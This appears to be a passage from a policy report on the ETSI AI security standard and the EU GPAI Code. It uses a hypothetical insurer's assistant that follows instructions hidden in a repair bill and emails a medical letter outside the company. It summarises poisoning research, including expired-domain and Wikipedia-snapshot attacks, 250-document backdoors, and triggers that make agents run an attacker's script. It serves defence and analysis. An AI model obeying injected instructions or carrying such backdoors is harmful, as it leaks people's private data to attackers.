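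The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, lists four responsibilities that a company has to allocate:

- Risk ownership is the job of managing a risk, including decisions about how to reduce it.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and keeping watch on how they handle the risk.
- Risk assurance is an independent judgement of whether the company's measures are adequate.
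- Risk oversight is supervision of all this from the top of the company.

The company must describe the allocation of responsibilities in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that explains how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible need suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, the company should promote a healthy risk culture, so that these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

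The division resembles the "three lines of defence", an older way of organising risk management. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a version for AI companies in which the research team is the first line, and its head reports to the chief executive. The risk management team, under a chief risk officer, is the second line and reports to the board or its risk committee. Internal audit is the third and reports to the board or its audit committee. The separate reporting lines are meant to stop a chief executive who wants to release a model from simply overruling everyone who has doubts about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies similar tests when judging AI companies from outside, including whether a company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function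 and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk.

Under this scheme, the insurer's claims director would remain the risk owner. The head of security would support and monitor the director, internal audit would provide assurance, and a board committee would have oversight. A small integrator could not fill four posts, but it could at least ensure that the engineer who built the email tool is not the only person who approves it. Paying an outside tester would help, and ETSI already recommends using independent security testers.

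Measure 8.1 is not a substitute for ETSI's division of duties because it covers only the model company in the example, and only if its model is capable enough. It allocates work within that company but does not set where the company's duties end and those of the integrator and the insurer begin, although the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does expect signatories to cooperate with other firms along the AI value chain. ETSI divides duties between firms but specifies almost nothing about the people inside them.

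The four defined responsibilities also left open questions for the companies that signed. The European Commission's report covers Measures 8.1 to 8.3 but concentrates on 8.1, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the measure from its wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist.

### How an organisation shows that it conforms

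ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, to explain how to assess an AI system against the European standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to the news service Wired-Gov, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since, although the standard already says it "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems". Some respondents to the UK consultation had asked for a certification scheme, and the government said it was discussing this with the certification industry. For now, a customer told that a supplier follows the standard is mostly relying on the supplier's own judgement.

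The specification on continuous auditing, TS 104 008, is available but more general. A different ETSI committee wrote it, and it does not mention the European standard on AI security. An organisation can use it to check an AI system against almost any set of requirements, including laws, standards, company policies and customers' demands. TS 104 008 argues that a traditional audit covers only one point in time, while a new model or new data may change an AI system the following week.

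The method starts by listing the requirements that apply to a particular system. For each requirement, the organisation identifies the risks behind it, defines a measurable criterion, sets a threshold and decides how to measure it. Stakeholders review and approve this plan. Software then gathers evidence, compares the results with the thresholds and reports whether the system conforms. A new cycle starts on a schedule or after an event such as an update, a security anomaly or a marked change in the data. If the system does not conform, the organisation corrects the fault and checks the correction in the next cycle.

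ETSI illustrates the method with an imaginary company whose AI assistant, much like the insurer's, reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies. The company wants to keep personal data such as names and telephone numbers out of the assistant's answers and logs. The compliance department is responsible for the requirement, quality engineers for the metric and the team that runs the model for the measurement. Software scans the answers and logs every week and after each new deployment, and the company keeps the evidence for 180 days. In the sample report, the scan detects personal data in 0.3% of the items, which is below the 0.5% threshold, so the system passes.

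Every step in the example has an assigned department and a piece of evidence, but much depends on the threshold. The requirement is that no personal data should appear in clear text, but the company's engineers decided that a rate below 0.5% was an acceptable risk, partly because scanners raise false alarms. Almost 50 of every 10,000 summaries could therefore contain personal data and the system would still conform. A customer would need to object when the plan came up for approval, since the later reports would only show a pass.

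The European standard on AI security would leave even more to the organisation applying it, because none of its 72 provisions contains a numerical threshold. Software can fairly easily check permissions by comparing the approved list with the actual settings every day, but people can disagree about whether guidance for end-users is "accessible" or protections for model weights are "proportionate". An organisation could measure something related, such as the share of staff who open the guidance, and score well on it without meeting the requirement.

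Continuous auditing does not guarantee an independent opinion. ETSI allows three routes:

- In a self-assessment, the organisation under audit, usually the provider of the system, also acts as auditor and announces the result.
- In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the provider's report and evidence and reaches its own conclusion.
- For certification, an accredited body audits the results and can issue or withdraw a certificate. ETSI suggests that it could monitor the evidence automatically and keep the certificate up to date.

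ETSI calls independence a fundamental requirement in all cases, which is hard to reconcile with the first route. An outside auditor also starts with measurements that the provider chose and collected. The method makes the provider responsible for the integrity of this evidence and the certification body for assessing it impartially.

The continuous auditing method also doesn't match the division of security duties, because it usually treats the provider as the organisation under audit. Providers receive the full documentation, while AI operators receive "monitoring dashboards and alerts". Yet system operators are solely responsible for 11 security provisions and share responsibility for another 33. An audit of the integrator alone would not establish whether the insurer had kept its logs or limited access to its files, so the insurer would need an audit of its own.

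For systems with several suppliers, ETSI proposes a "chain of assurance". Each supplier assesses its own component and publishes the result in machine-readable form, and the final provider's assessment draws on it automatically. The integrator could then see at once if the model stopped conforming, provided the model company agreed to offer such a feed. The weakness is that each firm vouches only for its own contribution. The integrator might show that its search respects employees' access rights, and the insurer might show that it reviews those rights every year, but the assistant could still be running under a shared account that can open every claim. Someone would have to test the assembled system with the insurer's real accounts and permissions to find that fault.

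## What are developers responsible for?

The 20 provisions that apply to developers alone mostly concern things that only the maker of a model or system can see or change. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Developers shall | Developers should | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the system | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts; document the design and maintenance plans | Include security details in the documentation; log changes to system prompts and configuration | Tampering that nobody notices or can trace |
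| Records of training data | Document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they use it | Record at least the source and the date | Data poisoning |
| Released files | Publish cryptographic hashes of model components | | Altered model files |
| Confidentiality | Control attacks through an API; separate development environments; protect confidential data and weights | Check that outputs do not reveal the model or its data | Theft, copying and model inversion |
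| Design | Manage the risks of functions the system does not need | Make outputs easy for people to assess; verify that the data custodian's controls are in place | Attacks through unused functions; errors that staff miss |
| Testing | Test everything they release as part of a security assessment | Share the findings with system operators; check that outputs give users no unintended influence | Flaws that the developer could have found |
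| Updates | Plan for risks that they cannot patch | Test major updates as new versions; help system operators to evaluate model changes | New or permanent flaws |

In the insurer example, the model company and the integrator are both developers, and ETSI does not explain how to divide these provisions between two developers of the same system. The sensible reading is that each firm is responsible for what it made. The model company would keep records of the training data and protect the weights, while the integrator would log changes to the system prompt and switch off functions that the assistant does not need. Each would have to test its own product before releasing it.

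### Audit trails

An audit trail is a dated record of changes and who made them. It helps a developer find and reverse an attacker's changes, although it does not stop the attack. If an intruder in the integrator's network deleted the line in the system prompt that forbids the assistant to email claims files outside the company, the audit trail would show when this happened and which account was used. The integrator could then restore the old prompt and check every email the assistant had sent since the deletion.

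A careful intruder would also try to erase the record. For critical systems with compliance requirements, Sotiropoulos recommends write-once storage, which nobody can alter. The same guide advises developers of chatbots that retrieve documents to log the search terms and the identifiers of the documents found. With that log, the integrator could tell which repair bill the model had been given when it sent a file to a stranger.

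ETSI is inconsistent about whether developers must log changes to system prompts. Principle 2 requires an audit trail that includes prompts, but Principle 8 only recommends logging these changes. A developer without such a log could hardly meet Principle 2, so it is safer to treat both as requirements.

### Where public training data came from

Developers must document public training data because it may have been poisoned. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so the records are mainly useful for investigations. If a researcher reports that a website carried poisoned text from March to June, a developer with good records can check whether it copied the site in those months.

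The date matters because a web page can change after someone has chosen it for a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. Some addresses belong to expired domains, which anyone can buy. For $60, Carlini's team could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images.

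The team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of the dataset, leaving the public version unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched for signs that somebody had already used this method against two of the datasets, and found none.

A second attack used Wikipedia. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the text into the snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

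### How much poison does an attacker need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, as earlier researchers usually assumed. If so, poisoning a larger model would require more documents, because larger models train on more data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

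The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. In this case, the intended behaviour was writing gibberish.

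The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The integrator would face this risk if it fine-tuned a model on old claims, because adding more genuine claims would do little to reduce the effect of a fraudster's claims.

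The experiment was limited to gibberish, which is easy to produce and does much less damage than a leaked file. The researchers put the poison into the data themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could get it past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Two papers from 2026 took up these questions.

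In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a poisoned comment on a public web page would end up in training data. They simulated the process on real pages instead of posting anything. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. When the pages were converted to plain text, 71.9% of the comments survived, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

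At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. Trying only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300 by the same figures, although some of those sites restrict who can post. Text in automated advertisements, by contrast, did not reach the training data, because it was missing from the plain text that crawlers save.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison could make an agent do something harmful. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text that was 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

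The backdoor survived the clean training. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The file path is more worrying because it could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to plant it.

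But 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not test the file-path trigger with so few poisoned documents. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence about simple behaviours, but not a reliable general estimate of how many an attacker needs.

The evidence about model size is also mixed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models lost more of it in later training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one ten times larger kept under 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different amounts of training data, and neither tested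 models close to the size of today's strongest.

### What data records can and cannot do

These experiments are a good reason to keep records, because filters may miss poison that reads like ordinary prose. But a record only helps once somebody knows where to look. The address and date also don't preserve the page's contents, so if the page has changed, a developer that discarded its copy cannot check what the model learned from it. ETSI describes the address and date as a minimum, and a developer would be wise to keep the text as well, or at least a hash of it.

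Finding a poisoned page in the records doesn't show how it affected the model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of this field, explains that a model does not store its training data in its original form, so nobody can look up a document in the weights. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to label its answers with the dataset responsible for them. This could narrow a search to one dataset, but only if the developer had added the labels during training.

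Developers also cannot wait until an incident to record where their data came from. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that traces individual records in a dataset to their origin, and lists as a limitation that users cannot add this information to existing datasets.

### How a hash reveals an altered file

Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for any model components that they make available to others. The threat is that someone replaces or alters a file between the developer and the system operator, for example on a website that hosts copies of many models. The check has four steps:

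1. The developer runs the finished model file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
2. The developer publishes the string somewhere that an attacker who controls the download site cannot change.
3. The system operator downloads the file and runs it through the same function.
4. The operator compares the two strings. If they differ in even one character, the operator does not load the file.

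The check works because a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The check would also reveal an attacker's change to one weight among billions, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

A matching hash shows that the operator has the file the developer hashed, but not that the file was sound. If poisoned training data had planted a backdoor in the model, the hash would still match. The developer also needs to hash every component, including adapters and the tokenizer, not just the weights.

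Hashes do little for the insurer's integrator, because the model company runs the model on its own servers and never hands over the file. The integrator would need evidence that those servers are running the approved weights. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry, treats such evidence as a subject for research.

Someone also has to check the files against their hashes. Carlini and colleagues found that two older face datasets came with hashes, but nearly all the third-party download tools ignored them. Strict checks on web data also raise many false alarms, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. About 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within months of its release, and none of the changes the researchers sampled looked malicious. Checks on model files raise fewer false alarms, because a developer has no reason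 to alter a released file without issuing a new version.

### How a rate limit slows copying

A developer that offers an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' programs send requests to a model, must apply controls against attacks through the API. ETSI gives limits on the rate of requests as an example.

One such attack is model extraction. The attacker sends the model many questions and uses the answers to train a second model that behaves similarly. The attacker never obtains the weights, but may get much of their value.

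Suppose this takes 10 million answers. At 100 requests a second, the attacker would need about 28 hours. If the developer limits each account to 60 requests a minute, one account would need about 116 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But an attacker with 100 accounts would again need only about 28 hours. A rate limit therefore works only if the developer also makes it hard to open many accounts, or watches for accounts that behave alike. Sotiropoulos recommends looking for sudden spikes in repetitive queries, but gives no number for the limit, writing only "X requests per minute per user".

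That limit is hard to set because legitimate customers can look like attackers. If 600 claims staff each use the assistant once every five minutes, the integrator's single account sends 120 requests a minute, twice the limit in the example. The model company would have to give the integrator a higher limit and find other ways to detect misuse of that account.

ETSI also says that a rate limit can stop an attacker from rapidly poisoning a model, but this applies only if the model learns from what its users send. A rate limit offers almost no protection from prompt injection, because one repair bill with a hidden instruction may be enough for the attack to succeed.

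### Separate environments

Developers shall do their development and model tuning in dedicated environments, with technical controls that keep these separate and give people and programs only the access they need. The live system is usually the most exposed to outsiders, and separation should prevent an intruder who breaks into it from reading the training data or tampering with the next version of the model. In practice, this means separate accounts and networks, and an approval step before a new version goes live. Sotiropoulos also suggests that developers build and test chatbots with synthetic documents, so that engineers don't need customers' real files.

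ETSI requires training data that does not come from public sources to stay in the training and development environments. If the integrator fine-tuned a model on old claims and the assistant also searched those claims in daily use, the rule, read literally, would bar the live system from holding them. ETSI presumably means only the copy made for training, but the wording is not limited to that copy.

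### Are "proportionate protections" enough for model weights?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's rate limits, filters or logs. The thief can also retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The European standard has one sentence on this threat that applies to developers alone, and it requires them to give "proportionate protections" to any weights or training data that may be confidential.

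ETSI does not define "proportionate". For this provision, Sotiropoulos only refers to the general measures for sensitive data, which include encryption, multi-factor authentication, role-based access, and alerts for unusual activity. Elsewhere, the guide advises the provider of a large model to keep its weights in isolated storage.

A flexible word makes sense in a baseline because the same requirement has to suit both a small company with a fraud detector and a laboratory with one of the world's most capable models, and because a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date. The word also avoids burdening developers who publish their weights, since those weights are not confidential.

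However, developers can choose which harms their protections should be proportionate to. A company will consider what it would lose if a competitor obtained its model. But if one of the strongest models were stolen, much of the harm could fall on other people, for instance if criminals used it to break into computer networks. The standard includes no instruction to count that harm, and it covers risks to AI systems rather than risks from them.

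The UK government treated weight theft as a serious problem in its call for information, published on 29 January 2026. It described AI models as "increasingly attractive targets for sophisticated attackers" and listed model theft first among the things a successful attack could involve. It also announced a joint research programme between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC.

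The programme may cover several kinds of protection that go well beyond passwords and encrypted storage:

- cryptographic controls that limit how anyone can access or copy the weights
- hardware that protects data while a computer is using it
- ways of detecting data theft over the fast connections between AI chips
- defences against queries that extract information about a model from its answers

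The UK government asked which of these methods were mature, what they would cost and whether companies could add them to existing data centres. It noted that strong protection must not undermine performance and availability. These questions came almost exactly a year after the UK Code, which suggests ETSI had no settled list of advanced measures to adopt.

The call invited model developers to describe the threats they considered most significant and the limits of their current defences. Outsiders may learn little from the answers, because the government asked for high-level submissions and said only that it might publish a short, unattributed summary of themes.

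"Proportionate protections" is a reasonable requirement for most developers but too vague for the strongest models. ETSI could make it more useful by specifying the kind of attacker the developer has to withstand, such as a criminal group, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service, and by requiring evidence from tests. It could do this without choosing the technology.

### Fewer functions and clearer outputs

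Developers shall manage the security risks of model functions that a system does not need. ETSI gives the example of a model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. Every extra kind of input gives an attacker another place to hide an instruction. The insurer's assistant needs images, because customers send scanned bills, but not audio. The integrator could block audio files before they reach the model.

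The model company can make this easier by offering narrower services. Sotiropoulos suggests a separate API for customers who need only text, and a fixed choice of voices instead of a function that can imitate any voice. The requirement is to manage the risk, so a developer with other controls in place may keep an unused function.

Developers should make it easy for staff to check the outputs that staff are responsible for. For example, the assistant could link each statement in a summary to the supporting passage in the medical letter. A claims handler could then spot an invented injury or a sentence that came from a hidden instruction. Sotiropoulos also warns against designs that train people to click "approve" without thinking.

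Developers should also verify that the system has the security controls the data custodian specified. If the insurer requires the assistant to delete customers' documents after 30 days, the integrator should check that they are deleted, including from backups and logs.

### Testing before release

Developers must test all models, applications and systems as part of a security assessment before releasing them to system operators or end-users. ETSI does not specify which attacks to try or what result counts as a pass. A developer could meet the wording with a brief test, but that would be hard to defend because developers must also design systems to withstand attacks.

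Developers should also check that outputs do not let people reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data. One method is to give the model the beginning of a confidential training record and see whether it completes the rest. Another is to compare its answers on training records with its answers on similar records outside the training data. A consistent difference would leave the model open to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Developers can also make the model harder to copy by checking that the API does not return unnecessary detail, such as the probability of every possible next word.

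It is odd that this check is only recommended. Developers are required to protect confidential training data from theft, but an attacker might get the same data without breaking in, by asking the model questions.

Another recommendation is that developers check that outputs do not give system operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". For example, if an AI assistant reveals its system prompt, a user can look for wording that gets around the prompt's rules.

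Even thorough testing may miss a backdoor, because the tester does not know the trigger. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned models that scored about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. A developer that tested only normal use would have had no reason to suspect them.

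### Updates and flaws that nobody can patch

Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. An update can change how a model responds to an attack, even unintentionally, so earlier test results may no longer apply. ETSI does not define "major". Even one new sentence in the system prompt may make an attack possible, so the integrator would do better to judge a change by what it could affect than by its size. Developers should also help system operators evaluate changes, for example by providing preview versions.

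This provision is a recommendation, but testing everything before release is a requirement. A developer that released a heavily altered model without testing it would probably breach that requirement, whatever it called the new version.

Some flaws, possibly including prompt injection, have no patch. Graf and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch, which can take months. For such cases, developers shall have mechanisms and contingency plans to reduce the risk. Sotiropoulos describes several in the guidance on incidents, including returning to an earlier version, switching to another provider's model and using a basic mode with pre-written answers.

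Restricting what a system can do is often the quickest remedy. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work even if nobody has identified the trigger. The integrator could also turn off the assistant's email tool within minutes and leave the summaries running.

Restoring an earlier version of a model is less reliable after data poisoning. If the developer trained both versions on the same web pages, the old version may have the same backdoor as the new one. The developer would need its training data records to know which version was safe to restore.

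## What are system operators responsible for?

The provisions that apply only to system operators are about running a system, while those that apply only to developers are mostly about building one. The table lists ETSI's 11 provisions for operators.

| Task | Strength | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Apply controls to the risks found in the threat analysis | Shall | 5.1.3-1.3 |
| Get assurance from outside parties responsible for risks in the operator's infrastructure | Should | 5.1.3-3 |
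| Tailor disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | Shall | 5.2.1-3 |
| Be able to restore a known good state | Should | 5.2.1-3.1 |
| Justify in writing any use of poorly documented or insecure models or components | Shall | 5.2.3-2 |
| Share those reasons with end-users | Shall | 5.2.3-2.2 |
| Tell end-users before updating a model | Shall | 5.2.3-4 |
| Give guidance on appropriate use, limitations and failure modes | Shall | 5.3.1-2.1 |
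| Tell end-users about security updates | Shall | 5.3.1-2.2 |
| Log system and user actions | Shall | 5.4.2-1 |
| Analyse the logs for attacks and changes in behaviour | Should | 5.4.2-2 |

In the examples below the insurer is the system operator, although the integrator may share that role.

### How much risk to accept

The operator chooses controls for the risks that a threat analysis identifies. ETSI lets the operator consider the cost of each control and its own risk tolerance, meaning how much loss it is prepared to accept.

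Suppose the insurer expects to receive five repair bills a year that contain hidden instructions, and its tests suggest that one attack in 50 succeeds. It would leak a customer's file about once every ten years. If each leak costs £200,000, the expected loss is £20,000 a year. For £5,000, the integrator could restrict outgoing email to addresses already on the claim. This might stop nine attacks in ten, so it is clearly worth doing. Having staff approve every email as well is harder to justify. At 30 seconds each, approving 50,000 emails a year would cost about £10,000 in wages and prevent at most the remaining £2,000 of expected loss.

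The result depends heavily on the number of attacks, which is the hardest figure to estimate. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), Peter Haigh warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If AI made these attacks so cheap that the insurer received 50 a year, the remaining loss would be £20,000, and the approval step would pay for itself by stopping just over half of them.

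Operators therefore need to redo their risk assessments even if their own systems haven't changed. ETSI requires a new assessment when somebody adds or changes a setting, but otherwise only recommends regular reviews. Sotiropoulos takes "regularly" to mean anything from continuously, where the risk is high, to once a year, where it is low.

The calculation can leave out other people's losses, as with developers' "proportionate" protections for model weights. An insurer could follow the provision while ignoring the distress of a customer whose medical letters have reached a stranger.

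### Assurance from suppliers

The insurer cannot inspect the model company's servers, so it should get assurance that other firms can deal with the risks they are responsible for. Good evidence would include an independent tester's report on the assistant and a contract term that sets how quickly each firm must respond to a reported flaw. A supplier's own answers to a questionnaire are weaker evidence, because the insurer cannot check them.

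Operators often struggle to get better evidence. The Local Government Association's *Call for views on the cyber security of AI* says that a lack of transparency in the software market makes it hard for councils to assess security risks. The association, which represents councils, wants mandatory standards with outside verification. It also wants public buying organisations to assess products centrally, so that each council does not have to do it alone.

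The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The figure was 12% for firms with fewer than ten employees and 48% for those with 250 or more. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which covered 521 medium and large businesses and 273 charities with incomes above £1 million, also found that supplier management was a continuing weakness.

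Asking does not always help, either. One medium-sized business told DSIT's interviewers that it had pointed out the lack of multi-factor authentication in its new customer-management software, but it adopted the software anyway.

### Written reasons for using a weak component

If the assistant uses an open-source program to read scanned bills, and that program has one volunteer maintainer and no security documentation, the insurer must be able to justify the choice in writing. A useful record would describe what is missing, which alternatives the insurer considered and why it rejected them. ETSI's example of a reason is that no other supplier offers the component.

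ETSI does not define "well-documented", which creates a problem with commercial models. Developers *should* give system operators their documentation, and it *should* cover the sources of training data, the guardrails and the ways the model might fail. If the model company withholds this information, it has ignored only a recommendation. But the insurer is then using a poorly documented model, so it is arguably required to explain why.

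The insurer must also share its reasons with end-users in an accessible way. For claims staff, a page on the company's internal website would do. For a public chatbot, the readers may include attackers, who could learn which component is insecure and target it, but the text makes no exception for this. A sensible operator would publish the reasons and precautions but keep details of unfixed flaws private, although a strict auditor might object that the operator had not shared the full document.

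### Guidance and notices for end-users

Guidance on limitations is useful only if it is specific enough to change what people do. Claims staff cannot act on a warning that "AI can make mistakes". The insurer could instead warn them that the assistant may follow instructions hidden in a customer's document or leave out a medical condition that a letter mentions only once. It could then tell them to check every payment against the original bill and to report any email they did not request.

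The insurer has to tell staff before it updates the model. A short message with the date, the expected changes and a contact would be enough. Staff who notice strange summaries the next day can then connect them with the update.

Operators must also inform end-users "proactively" about security updates, but ETSI does not say whether to do so before or after the update. When a security fix is a new model, the notice has to come first, even in an emergency. Describing an unfixed flaw to the public could invite attacks, so an operator could announce the update beforehand and explain the flaw afterwards.

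### When a hosted model changes without the operator's consent

The duty to give notice assumes that the operator decides when the model changes, but in the insurer's case the model company decides. It can replace the weights, adjust its filters or alter the serving software while the integrator's program keeps requesting the model by the same name. If the insurer does not know about a change beforehand, it cannot warn staff or test the new model in advance.

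Many operators are in a similar position. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) found that businesses most often adopted AI by buying external software or ready-to-use systems. The share ranged from 38% to 60%, depending on the type of AI.

ETSI suggests versioned APIs as one solution, which let the integrator request a particular version of the model, such as the one released on 3 March, instead of the newest. The assistant then moves to a new model only when the integrator changes the request. But ETSI mentions versioned APIs only as an example in a recommendation to developers, whereas it requires operators to notify end-users. This fits poorly with the UK government's 2024 statement that its approach places responsibility for robust security on those who develop technology.

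Even with a versioned API, the model company will probably withdraw the old version at some point, and it could change the filters around the model without changing the version number. The insurer can partly protect itself by negotiating a notice period, if it has the bargaining power.

The integrator can also look for unannounced changes by repeating the same test every day. Suppose it gives a test copy of the assistant 200 documents with harmless hidden instructions, and the assistant normally obeys 1% of them, or about two. If the runs are independent, an alarm set at seven or more would go off by chance on fewer than one day in 200. If a change raised the true rate to 5%, the alarm would go off on about 88% of days. The integrator would learn of the change only after it happened, so the limits on what the assistant may access have to hold in the meantime.

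### What a useful log entry contains

ETSI requires operators to log "system and user actions" but does not specify which fields to record. Two draft standards are more detailed. One, from ISO/IEC, two international standards bodies that publish jointly, separates required fields from recommended ones and covers storage, access and privacy. The other, the European *prEN 18229-1*, has a section on logging events that help the organisation running a system to monitor it.

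For the insurer's assistant, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 9 April, 10:42; request 58213 | The order of events across different firms' logs |
| User and task | Claims handler 17; summarise claim 1182 | What a person actually asked for |
| Documents retrieved | Claim form and repair bill from claim 1182; medical letter from claim 967 | Whether the assistant opened files from other claims |
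| Versions in use | Model of 3 March; prompt 14; document index of 8 April; permission set 6 | Whether a recent change could be the cause |
| Tool use | Email to an outside address, with the medical letter attached | What left the company |
| Approval | None | Whether anyone had a chance to stop it |

The assistant routinely retrieves documents and sends emails. This case is unusual because the handler asked only for a summary, yet the assistant opened a letter from another claim and sent it to an outside address. Software could raise an alert whenever a request for a summary leads to an email, or when the recipient's address does not appear on the claim. Investigators would then start with the claim form and repair bill, because a customer supplied both.

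The log also needs protection. If it contains the full text that the model read, it is a second copy of customers' medical letters. The insurer could store only document numbers and hashes, but then it could not reconstruct what the model had read if someone deleted the original. As a compromise, it could keep the full text for a few weeks, accessible only to a handful of investigators, and keep the other fields for longer.

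### Telling drift from an attack

System operators must keep logs, but analysing them is only recommended, so an operator could meet every "shall" provision without reading its logs. DSIT found that 48% of businesses used security monitoring tools or monitored user activity, rising to 91% of large businesses. This monitoring may not cover their AI systems.

Log analysis can reveal data drift, a change over time in the material that a system receives. For example, after a wet winter the insurer might receive far more flood claims, with surveyors' reports unlike anything in its original tests. Staff might then have to correct 9% of summaries instead of 4%, although nobody has attacked the system.

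The pattern of errors can help identify the cause. Drift usually builds up over weeks and affects many staff. Malicious documents are more likely to cause errors in a few claims, perhaps from one customer or with the same odd wording. If the model company has changed the model, everyone's summaries may change at once, and the log may show a new version number. Poisoned training data is the hardest cause to recognise, because a backdoor can leave no trace in the log until somebody uses the trigger.

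These clues can be misleading because an attacker could make an attack look like drift by introducing malicious documents slowly. The security team would still need to read a sample of the affected documents.

### Restoring a known good state

ETSI requires operators to tailor their recovery plans to attacks on AI. This makes sense because ordinary disaster recovery restores a service that has stopped. After an attack, an AI system may still be running but doing what the attacker wants, and the latest backup may include the attacker's changes.

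For the insurer's assistant, a known good state is a set of versions that the firms have tested together, covering the model, the system prompt, the tool permissions and the document index (the searchable copy of the insurer's files used for retrieval). The newest backup of each part is not enough, because a system prompt written for one model may not restrain another.

| Part | Last tested version | Difficulty in restoring it |
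|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 March | Only the model company can provide it, and may have withdrawn it |
| System prompt | 14 | The firms have tested it only with the model of 3 March |
| Document index | 1 April | It lacks every genuine document that arrived later |
| Tool permissions | 6 | They may contain the weakness that the attacker used |

If the repair bill in the log entry arrived on 2 April, restoring the index of 8 April would bring the bill back. The insurer would have to restore the index of 1 April, then check the later documents for hidden text and add them again, except the bill. It would also have to move the bill out of the live files, or the next automatic update would put it back into the index.

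The permissions need a different solution. Permission set 6 passed its tests but let the assistant email a medical letter to a stranger, so going back to it would restore that weakness. The integrator would have to write a seventh set that restricts email to addresses on the claim, and test it with the other three parts. The email tool would have to stay off until the new set was ready.

No restoration would retrieve the medical letter. The recovery plan therefore also needs to say who contacts the customer.

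UK businesses are only partly prepared for recovery. DSIT found that 88% backed up their data in some form, but only 33% had a business continuity plan that covered cyber security, and 25% had a formal incident response plan. An ordinary backup of the insurer's files would miss the prompt and the permissions if these were stored on the integrator's computers.

### How many operators secure their AI?

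The government's first survey on this question, which it cited in its May 2024 consultation, is now mainly of historical interest. IFF telephoned 350 businesses in seven groups of industries in January and February 2024. It asked the 239 that already used AI whether they had any cyber security measures "explicitly regarding the AI technology" in use at their organisation. According to DSIT, 40% said yes, and most of the rest said no. The share saying yes was only 31% among businesses with fewer than ten employees, and also 31% among buyers of off-the-shelf products.

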